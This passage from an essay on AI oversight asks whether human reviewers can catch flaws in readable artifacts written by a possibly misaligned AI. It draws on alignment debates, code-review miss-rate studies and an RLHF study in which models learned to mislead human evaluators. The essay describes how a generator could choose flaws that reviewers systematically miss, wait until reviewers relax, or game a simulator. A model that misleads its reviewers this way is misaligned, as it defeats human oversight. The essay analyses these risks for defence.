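$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

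One bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so getting from the promising proposals to the correct ones takes 100 bits. Further selection for appearance can't supply those bits, because all $2^{200}$ proposals already look promising. The bits have to come from something else that favours correct proposals.

The commenter was asked whether so many false proposals would survive a serious review, and guessed how the number would shrink if Christiano spent longer on each.

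| Review | Proposals that look promising | Bits of selection still needed | Share that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick rating during training | $2^{300}$ | 200 | 1 in $10^{60}$ |
| One day | $2^{250}$ | 150 | 1 in $10^{45}$ |
| One month | $2^{200}$ | 100 | 1 in $10^{30}$ |
| Five years | $2^{150}$ | 50 | 1 in $10^{15}$ |

*The commenter's illustrative guesses, with $2^{100}$ correct proposals throughout. The shares are rounded to the nearest power of ten.*

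Nobody has measured these quantities. Wentworth reached the same conclusion without them, by considering all possible ten-page documents. Adding a complicated requirement to a search through a space that large shrinks the set of solutions exponentially. Being good is a complicated requirement on top of looking good, so documents that meet both are exponentially rarer than documents that look good.

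Christiano asked whether the argument applied equally to a human author. If it did, nearly everything people wrote that looked like good alignment research would be persuasive and wrong, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". He preferred to think about delegating the work to sociopathic people. Fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing the research if the evaluation is short, but he expects good work to soon become easier if the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are looking for flaws, at least for some kinds of work.

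Wentworth answered that people judging human work can also consider the reasoning behind it, since an author has some access to that reasoning and can show it to others. A person finds it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. But an AI might think so differently from people that it would find inventing a human-looking train of thought easier than following one. Another commenter added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but that nobody is likely to have selected them to look secure while being insecure.

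This seems to be the right answer to Christiano's objection, but it also limits what the counting can prove. A count of documents gives the odds only for someone who picks documents at random, and neither people nor AI systems write that way. Human researchers do better than the count implies because most of them are trying to be right, and that supplies many of the missing bits. An AI that was trying to be right could supply them too. The argument does show that approval can't substitute for trying to be right.

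The proportion of good candidates hardly matters when the generator is misaligned. In the grid example, only about one in 1,800 of the lists the engineers would approve was dangerous, a far more favourable proportion than in the commenter's example. Even so, the generator needs only about eleven bits of selection to find a dangerous one.

In his reply, Leike separated a strong claim from a weaker one. The strong claim is that people without help can recognize good proposals, or at least never accept bad ones. Rejecting good proposals matters less, he noted, because the AI can produce more. He thought the strong claim was unlikely, though he wasn't certain it would fail for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they could generate them with the same assistance.

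Some participants thought that if people can't recognize good proposals, they are in trouble with or without AI, because nobody could persuade others to adopt a good human proposal. One commenter worried instead that people accept informal arguments too readily, so bad proposals would win support as well. The example was AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning which attacks a cipher must withstand, and they still can't prove it secure. Christiano maintained that it is still easier to recognize a good cipher than to invent one, and easier to recognize an attack than to devise one. Even if he is right, the history of AES suggests that fields are slow to develop the ability to check. The engineers reading the grid list may not yet have that ability for the kinds of rules a new generator would write.

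### When the reviewer lacks what the author knew

A reviewer can be more intelligent than the author and still be unable to judge the work. Christiano named this the problem of informed oversight, and his original illustration was plagiarism. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* retells it with an AI that has to write an original critical analysis, using a library but not copying from it. An overseer who hasn't read the right book can't tell whether the AI composed a good paragraph or lifted it. If the overseer rewards essays that look original, nothing discourages the AI from copying from obscure books.

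Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. Agent $A$ produces an output $y$, and a smarter agent $B$, who cares about $U(y)$, gives it a reward $B(y)$. If $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to $A$, meaning roughly that $A$ can't predict in which direction $B$ will be wrong, $A$ does best by maximizing $U(y)$. This condition can fail because $A$ may have had thoughts while producing $y$ that never occurred to $B$.

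In one of Arbital's examples, $A$ solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits only part of its answer. $B$ can also solve the puzzle but finds a different solution, so it doesn't learn whether $A$'s part belongs to a valid solution. In another example, $B$ wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but it can't tell which pictures contain them, so it has to reward all the pictures equally.

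A comment on the page brings out an important difference between the Sudoku and picture examples. $A$ can prove that its Sudoku fragment is good by revealing the rest of the solution, and $B$ can encourage this by rewarding only proven answers. Someone who knows the code can likewise prove that a picture contains a hidden message, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The commenter therefore asked how an overseer could get an agent to reveal the arguments against its own work.

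Most of what reviewers want to know about the grid list is like the picture case. A generator can easily show that a line does what it appears to do, but it can't briefly show that nothing is wrong with it.

The obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its output, but this requires the overseer to understand how the agent thinks, which reviewers of a small, readable artifact hoped to avoid. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* tries adjusting the rewards so that the agent always prefers a permitted action to one the overseer has marked as forbidden, though the overseer still has to recognize some of the forbidden actions.

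### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more basic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that a powerful AI considers options people would not think of, so they can't mentally check them all. The consequences of its output also depend on the real world, a huge domain that nobody fully knows. He concludes that people can't tell by inspecting an AI's output whether the consequences will be good.

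He applies this to what he calls pivotal acts, meaning actions large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. If people can't already carry out such an act themselves, the AI's plan must rely on something they don't know about the world, so they can't work out everything the plan would do. He argues that people could fully understand the effects of an AI's plan in advance only if the AI were much weaker than humans in that domain. They couldn't be sure of fully understanding even a plan from an equally intelligent person who was trying to fool them.

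Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky compares the situation to showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. He uses the comparison mainly to warn that an AI could manipulate human minds by means people wouldn't understand even after seeing them. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe.

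The comparison also fits an artifact that people can read completely. But people can find out whether a machine works without understanding why it does. The thirteenth-century buyer could switch the air conditioner on and feel the cold air, but wouldn't learn from this whether the fluid in its pipes was poisonous. Similarly, the grid operator can run the list in a simulation and confirm that it keeps most of the region supplied, but the simulation will show only the kinds of harm that its designers knew to include.

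Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) calls Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Christiano writes that practical experience in research and development shows that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. He states this disagreement, like most on his list, without arguing for it, but several others on the list bear on it.

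Christiano rejects the idea that everything depends on one pivotal act. AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller steps, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risk convincingly, so reviewers would never have to approve a single plan to save the world. He also doubts that early systems will rely on knowledge people lack. They might transform research through speed and low cost while understanding much the same things as human experts. He sees no reason to expect them to become superhuman at manipulating people before they become superhuman at research, particularly if their developers train them mainly for research.

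He also doesn't think people need to rely on the goodwill of the AI systems that do the checking. Developers could search for a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, and train it to succeed at this. The risk that two systems might cooperate against their overseers would then matter only if the training failed to produce a real critic.

These replies are persuasive about systems slightly more capable than people, but Christiano concedes much of the case about stronger ones. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he agrees that there is probably no reward function that people should let an arbitrarily intelligent AI optimize as hard as possible. A footnote lists difficulties he considers at least as serious as Yudkowsky's. An AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognize the tampering, however long they examined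 the proposed actions. Other bad actions might have no recognizable consequences for many years. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much useful work people can get from AI before inspection fails.

### Which work can people evaluate?

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its contents or find out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation combines the two, and people rely more on the process when they can't judge the output well. They usually have decent evidence that a human colleague was trying to do good work, but they may not have such evidence for an AI.

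Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of judging outputs varies widely between fields. The easiest have a single number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. Ordinary science is harder, because researchers must also judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. Still, scientists have a good record of reaching agreement, which he credits to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Economists have more trouble, partly because they often can't run controlled experiments.

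Work that he calls conceptual, such as philosophy and futurism, is the hardest to evaluate. People can think and argue about a claim in these fields, but no experiment or proof settles it, and disagreements can last indefinitely. Some alignment research is like this, including developing overall safety strategies and theories of what agents are. Much of the rest is experimental, and he is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it well enough to automate it. They could then use the automated researchers to test and improve methods for evaluating conceptual work.

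Carlsmith's account gives some support to both Christiano and Wentworth. Christiano said that the gap between recognizing and generating good work is enormous in mathematics and large in physics and computer science, with alignment research somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that evaluation is easy only where a field has found robust formulations of its basic concepts, which alignment research hasn't yet done. The account suggests that Wentworth's description fits conceptual research best, and that experiments can sometimes take the place of a good definition.

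The grid list includes tasks of each kind. A simulator can count the hours of lost supply under a proposed list. Checking whether the simulator represents the region accurately is ordinary science. Which districts should bear the cuts is a conceptual question, and the engineers may never agree on it.

Much of Carlsmith's optimism rests on his explicit assumption that the AI systems aren't scheming, meaning that they aren't secretly working to gain power. He considers this case first, and asks only that people evaluate research at the level of top human experts. But a scheming system that knows people are studying its behaviour can mislead them about how it will act later. A hostile generator could also submit a list that does well in the simulator but causes harm in some way the simulator doesn't represent. Experiments are therefore most useful against such a generator when it can't predict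 what the experimenters will measure.

### What computation can hide

Even a reviewer who knew everything about the world couldn't detect some hidden properties. Arbital gives a simplified version of its cat picture example that uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. $B$ wants strings of digits that $A$ generated at random, but can't distinguish them from strings that $A$ made by applying the function to a specially chosen input. Greater intelligence doesn't help $B$, because the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

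More generally, cryptography implies that some models can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient method of inspection would find. This need not be true of a small, readable artifact. Hiding behaviour this way requires a computation too complicated for anyone to reverse, and forty lines that each make one plain comparison are too simple to contain one. If a generator submitted something more elaborate, the reviewers could follow Christiano's advice and send it back.

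A small artifact may also have few enough inputs to test them all. For the grid list, a computer could test all 1.1 trillion combinations of yes-or-no facts and record which districts lose power in each. The engineers would then know every power cut the list could cause, but they would still have to recognize which ones were dangerous.

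## What do human reviewers miss in things they can read?

A table of every power cut the grid list could cause would have 1.1 trillion rows, so in practice the engineers will read the list's forty lines and judge the danger from them. Whether they notice the danger depends on where it is in the list and what they are looking for.

### Where danger can sit in forty lines

A line may do harm only in rare circumstances, such as very low reserve on a public holiday during a heatwave. Engineers who read its condition will probably picture an ordinary evening, and if the circumstances have never occurred, they can't discover their mistake from past records.

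Lines that are each safe alone can also cause harm together. Suppose two lines each cut power to the same district for two hours, and a clinic there has batteries that last three. The clinic keeps running through either cut alone, but if one directly follows the other, its batteries run out. A list of forty lines contains 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and no reviewer checks them all.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 people reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. This suggests that such mistakes depend partly on the artifact and not just on the reviewer's mood that day, although the experiment did not test whether the same person would make the same mistake twice.

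The danger may also be a missing line. The grid list cuts nobody's power if none of its conditions holds, so an emergency that the forty lines don't cover could bring down the whole grid. A reviewer can object to the missing line only if they have already thought of that emergency. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which tests AI reviewers, includes a function whose only fault was breaking an unwritten convention, which could not be detected from the code alone.

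The best evidence about omissions comes from people writing code, not reviewing it. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 44 professional developers who each completed two security tasks, one with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but none of them produced a fully secure implementation. In the first task, opening a secure connection to a server, nobody's code checked that the server's name matched the one on its certificate, so an attacker with a certificate for some other server could have intercepted the connection. In the second, letting a program read a Gmail account with the user's permission, every version that the researchers analysed lacked the same three protections. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the second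 task working, compared with 10 of 22 without it, but Copilot made no significant difference to security.

Everyone left out the same checks, which suggests a shared gap in knowledge rather than individual lapses. Most of the developers didn't recognize the problem afterwards either. They disagreed that their solution was secure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments. The study did not ask anyone to review another person's code, and its version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. Still, someone who wouldn't think to write a check seems unlikely to notice that it is missing.

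### Labels and what lies behind them

The names in a list can also mislead reviewers. A quantity called "reserve capacity" might include a power station that is closed for repairs, and every line that mentions it would then look correct but have the wrong effect.

This problem also arises in *concept bottleneck models*, which have to pass their predictions through concepts with human names. Madsen and colleagues describe the standard design, which dates from 2020, as two steps:

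$$x \xrightarrow{\phi} c \xrightarrow{\psi} y.$$

The first step, $\phi$, turns an input $x$ into a set of concept scores $c$. The second, $\psi$, predicts the answer $y$ from those scores alone, using a weighted sum in the original version. A model that grades arthritis from X-rays might first score "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space", then compute the grade from the two scores. The model is trained so that its scores match labels people have supplied and its final prediction is right.

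The second aim can corrupt the scores. Suppose people have labelled an image as showing bone spurs. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean yes, so the first aim barely distinguishes them. If the difference can give the second step other useful information, such as a hint about the patient's age, training will tend to use it that way. This is *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. A doctor reads 0.97 as strong evidence of bone spurs, when part of the number reflects the patient's age.

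Leakage can occur without bad intent, and accuracy tests won't expose it because it usually makes the model more accurate. Rounding each score to yes or no leaves much less room for it, but also discards information that the prediction may need. Madsen and colleagues describe adding an unnamed channel for whatever the named concepts miss, with a training penalty that pushes the channel and the concepts to carry different information. This makes leakage less useful to the model, but the reviewer can't read the unnamed channel.

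The grid list avoids this problem if its lines refer only to plain sensor readings. If a line refers to a score that a larger model computes, such as "district vulnerability", the engineers can read the line and still not know when it will take effect. They would also have to inspect the larger model, which is the kind of model they were trying to avoid.

Comments label a program's code but have no effect on what it does. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) still found that comments affected whether programmers adopted AI-written code, regardless of their expertise.

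### Many lists fit the same record

The engineers could also run the list on past data and see how well it would have done. A good result would be reassuring, but it wouldn't explain why the generator submitted this list and not another, because many readable models usually fit the same data about equally well. Let $L(f)$ be the error of a model $f$ on the data, $f^*$ the model with the lowest error, and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. The models that do almost as well as the best one form the set

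$$\{f : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

The set can be large for the grid list. If the conditions of two neighbouring lines have never both held in the same hour, swapping the lines changes nothing in the historical record. But on the first evening when both conditions hold, the order of the lines decides which districts lose power. A list with ten separate pairs like this has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions with the same record. Ten years of hourly data can include at most 87,600 of the 1.1 trillion combinations of facts, though many of the others could never occur.

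For the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues built two models of this kind. Both predicted the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side by adding up weighted facts about each apartment. One used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used those and six more facts. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers found twenty representative apartments on which the models' rounded predictions agreed. But they could not find a strangely configured apartment in their data on which both models made the same bad prediction.

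Accuracy can rule out bad lists, but it doesn't determine which good list the generator submits. The engineers could fit a second list themselves and study the situations where the two disagree, which would at least direct their attention to the unusual evenings.

### Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used those apartment models mainly to test whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated apartment prices. Some saw a model's prediction and the weights behind it, some saw only the prediction, and some had no model. For ordinary apartments, all the models gave the same predictions, so any difference in how closely people followed the predictions came from the presentation.

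The last two apartments were unusual. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overvalued a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment invented for the test. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 that caused the error was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

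People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at recognizing when it was badly wrong. Similarly, an engineer who can work out which line of the grid list takes effect on a given evening may still not recognize when the list is badly wrong.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw a model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note that an apartment's configuration was unusual, and this almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The researchers think the extra detail had overloaded people, so they failed to notice the odd apartment.

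The apartment's features caused these mistakes, which suggests that they were systematic, but a one-sentence warning removed the part that came from transparency. Nobody judged the same apartment twice under the same conditions, so the experiments can't show how much of the remaining error was random. The participants were also laypeople estimating prices, not experts deciding whether to approve a model. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that mistakes in a readable artifact are easy to notice.

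### Security flaws in plain sight

Experienced people reading work in their own field also miss a great deal. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The researchers had planted two well-known security flaws. The code scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method, and wrote users' unscrambled passwords and email addresses to an error log. Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, 7 noticed the outdated method and 1 noticed the passwords in the log. That reviewer worked at a bank that warned its staff about this kind of mistake.

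Reviewers were far more likely to find the flaws when asked for a security review. Of the 41 who were asked, 25 found the outdated method and 19 found the logged passwords. Many of those who missed the flaws under ordinary instructions presumably knew enough to find them but were checking other things. One said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", but thought they would probably have missed the flaw anyway.

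This kind of miss is systematic, because a reviewer who reads for style today will probably do so again next week. The reviewer knows enough to catch the problem, and a short instruction prevents many such misses. For the generator, it is a blind spot like any other, because all that matters is whether the generator can predict it.

Even with the instruction, 22 of the 41 reviewers missed the logged passwords. Two more groups received the same instruction and a checklist, with 22 items for one group and seven for the other. Both checklists included an item for each planted flaw, and the researchers asked reviewers to work through every item. The shorter checklist contained only items relevant to the code, but 22 of the 41 reviewers who used it missed the logged passwords, the same number as in the group given only the instruction.

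An earlier experiment comes closer to separating systematic misses from random ones, because its reviewers could look twice. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. One version was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The other didn't check whether a number was negative, which a user could exploit. Both flaws came from a missing check on what users enter, but only SQL injection is a textbook example. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

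| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

At least some of the first misses seem to have been systematic. If they had been purely random, a second look should have succeeded about as often as the first, even without a warning. About 18 more people would then have found the SQL injection and about 11 more the unchecked number, but only 13 and 7 did.

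The formula that Li and colleagues used for visual search gives a rough estimate of $d$, the share of reviewers who would miss a particular flaw every time. If both looks were equally effective, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both 0.35 for SQL injection and $P_{12}$ is 0.19, which makes $d$ about 13 percent. For the unchecked number, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both 0.79 and $P_{12}$ is 0.68, which makes $d$ about 58 percent. The warning should have made the second look more effective, in which case the true shares are higher. But eight people mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability and may have stopped looking, which would make the true shares lower.

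Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers had planted the ordinary bug to check that people were taking the task seriously, and those who found it were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. A second look helped less with the flaw that was already harder to see, as with the faint letters in the visual search experiments.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

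Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 percent reported requiring more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. If they still had doubts, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, and 19 percent said they would block a human-written one. But the survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure what reviewers missed. The paper also cites research on public code repositories in which many AI-written changes received no human review.

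Controlled experiments show less of this strictness. In the experiment on complex code, labelling a suggestion as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on whether people accepted it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to follow reviewers reading human-written code, some of it labelled as coming from a fictional AI tool. The reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but did not scrutinize it more closely.

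Reviewers may also become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points between reviewers' least and most experienced periods, while comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The increase tracked each person's experience rather than the calendar date, so better AI agents probably don't explain it. The typical code change didn't get smaller, and approval rates for human-written code in the same repositories fell.

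The study counted approvals and comments, not the flaws that got through, so it can't rule out that those reviewers had learned the agents were reliable. But a misaligned generator could make reviewers relax in the same way by submitting good work for a long time. The extra misses would probably be more random than those caused by a lack of knowledge, so additional reviewers could catch many of them, unless they had all relaxed in the same way.

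In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) suggests why reviewers might not notice that they don't understand the code they review. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it, or the change will fail. A reviewer faces no such test and can approve a change they wrongly believe they understand. Spinellis cites research in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. He also argues that a reviewer who thinks differently from the programmer can often spot a human mistake, while AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong. He bases his argument on general psychology and offers no data on code review.

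### Would another reviewer have caught it?

The results of experiments by Braz and colleagues show that the benefit of extra reviewers depends heavily on the flaw. The experiments didn't use review teams, so the table estimates the chance that five reviewers would all miss each flaw, assuming that each was picked at random from people like the volunteers and that nobody had asked them to look for security problems.

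| Planted flaw | One reviewer misses it | Five reviewers all miss it |
|---|---:|---:|
| SQL injection | 35% | 0.5% |
| Unchecked number | 79% | 30% |
| Outdated password method | 79% | 30% |
| Passwords in the error log | 97% | 86% |

The average miss rate for one reviewer is 72 percent. If the reviewers' misses were unrelated, that figure would imply that all five miss a flaw about 20 percent of the time. The average in the last column is 37 percent, because a flaw that is hard for one reviewer tends to be hard for the others. If a generator always used the flaw with the highest miss rate, the logged passwords, it would get past all five reviewers 86 percent of the time. That estimate is uncertain because only one of 33 reviewers caught the flaw, but even if the true miss rate were 85 percent, all five would miss it 44 percent of the time.

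Telling the five reviewers to look for security problems would help far more than hiring a sixth, but it requires someone to know what kind of problem they should look for. At the miss rate Braz and colleagues measured after that instruction, the chance that all five miss the logged passwords falls to about 4 percent.

Software engineers sometimes use the overlap between two inspectors to estimate how many faults remain. If one finds $n_1$ faults, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

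$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one engineer finds 12 faults in the grid list and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 / 8), and together they have found 14, which leaves an estimated one to find. This formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the engineers work independently. Faults that both engineers are unable to see don't affect any of the three counts, so the estimate would still be 15 even if there were fifty of them.

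In a larger test of agreement between groups, the organizers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gave about a tenth of the 2014 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A repeat in 2021 gave similar results. Expert judgments can therefore vary a lot, but much of the variation may come from taste, and two committees that disagree about a paper's importance may still have missed the same error. If the grid operator required two such groups to approve a list, their disagreements would mostly lead it to reject some good lists, and the danger would come from bad lists that both groups approved.

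Nearly all of this evidence concerns flaws that arose by accident or that researchers planted. In a 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues picked flaws that were common, well known and possible to find with a checklist, and confirmed in advance that two security engineers could find both. A generator optimized to get a flaw past review would favor flaws that are rare, little known and hard to find with a checklist, so the measured miss rates may be far too low for such flaws. The rates may also be too high for honest errors, because volunteers reviewing an unfamiliar program for a five-dollar charity donation probably take less care than engineers responsible for a power grid. None of these experiments measured how often people miss a flaw that a capable generator selected to escape their notice.

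## Do models rewarded for approval learn to produce convincing flaws?

The flaws in those code reviews were accidental or planted by researchers. Training can also favour flaws that escape notice, even if nobody intends it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a judge model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the original model to produce outputs that the judge rates highly. Training tends to remove flaws that raters notice, because they lower the rating, but it can leave the ones raters miss. It also encourages writing that makes flaws harder to notice, because such writing raises the rating.

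In the grid calculation, the generator searched through candidates just before submitting one. In RLHF, the search happens during training, over thousands of attempts, and leaves the model with habits. Because of these habits, the model could submit its first draft and still get a flaw past its reviewers, even if it has no goal that the flaw serves.

### Forty-five reviewers and two small models

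Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on people. They trained seven-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on two tasks that a computer could grade. In one, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that puzzle, which averaged 34.

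The study distinguishes three quantities. $R^*$ is whether an output is correct, $R^{\text{human}}$ is whether a reviewer accepts it, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score the model receives in training. Having people review every training attempt would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes for them to compute $R^{\text{train}}$. For the story questions, they tried two judge models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests.

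That crude rule predicted reviewers' verdicts better than actual correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and almost as well as one reviewer's verdicts predicted another's (0.63). A generator might therefore be able to predict roughly what its reviewers will accept without a detailed model of them.

After the training, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to the story questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Nobody was told whether an output came from before or after the training. Approval rose after the training even though correctness barely changed.

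| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (points) | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories, judge trained on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, judge trained on chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Results from Wen and colleagues. False acceptance covers only the tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.*

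In the first of these settings, reviewers made the wrong decision 58.5 percent of the time after the model's training, which is worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. Those judging stories used their full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of individual reviewers got worse, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

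Training changed the model's wrong outputs in ways that helped them get past the reviewers' checks. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first. They were also harder to follow, so reviewers relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a reviewer wrote.

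Each reviewer saw each question only once, so the study can't separate systematic misses from random ones. The programming misses look largely systematic, though, because another reviewer who wrote similar tests would have got the same reassuring results.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on $R^*$ itself. Correctness then rose, and the remaining wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the imperfect score caused the problem. The result is evidence of selection pressure but not of intent, because a model could acquire all these habits without any aim beyond what training had rewarded.

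The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on these programs. These models may have had no deceptive plan to detect, or the detector may work only on the kind of model it was first tested on. Either way, a detector that works on deliberate sabotage could still miss flaws that training has made convincing.

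### A judge that never saw the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), accepts that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but disputes that the experiment shows much about how strong this incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

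The judge models received the question, the two options and the argument without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training received little of each story, because the code cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The full stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the model could have processed about 4,000. The critics had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified about 86 to 88 percent of the cut ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

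A model in that position can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When the critics reproduced the original training, each of their models ended up giving the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

The critics then corrected the setup for the judge trained on chatbot preferences. They gave the full stories to both the judge and the model in training, replaced the original model with a newer one that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. During training, the scores the judge gave rose and accuracy increased from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed near 50.

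In another run, the critics kept the newer model but went back to the cut stories and the judge that couldn't see them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the pattern they had set out to explain, in which accuracy fell while the judge's score rose, did not reappear. So the missing text can't be the whole cause. The change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered, but the critics lacked the computing budget to find out which.

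The original study's first author told the critics that the judge's information was limited on purpose, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. The critics' argument is stronger. A developer who discovered that most of the training questions were unanswerable would normally fix them, so the story results are poor evidence about standard practice.

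The critics reran only one of the three settings, though, and they didn't repeat the human study. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They didn't rerun that training, so nobody knows how much the programming result would change if these problems were fixed.

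The human results also still need explaining, because the reviewers, unlike the judge model, could read the story and still accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. Training against a judge without the story produced arguments that also persuaded people who had it, at least when they had three minutes to check. The faulty setup therefore gives some evidence about cases where neither the judge nor the model can determine how good the work is.

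The corrected setup is evidence about the opposite case, where being right is the easiest way to win approval. A model trained on engineers' approval of grid lists would probably face both cases. It could win approval honestly by keeping more districts supplied, because a simulator can count the hours of supply. If the engineers had no good way to judge whether the cuts were fair, training would reward whatever made them look fair.

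The rerun also leaves open how convincing the remaining mistakes were. They could have become harder to notice, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict, even while their number fell. Suppose the wrong answers in the corrected setup had become as convincing as those in the original human study. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would go from

$$0.51 \times 0.467 \approx 0.24 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.28 \times 0.702 \approx 0.20.$$

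This combines figures from two different experiments, so it is only an illustration. Reviewers would accept fewer wrong answers overall, even though each wrong answer would be much more likely to get past them. That is a good trade if the model is honest and sometimes mistaken, but a bad one if it is misaligned, because it could then choose when to be wrong and would have learned how to make wrong answers convincing.

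### Rewarding a model for fooling a weaker one

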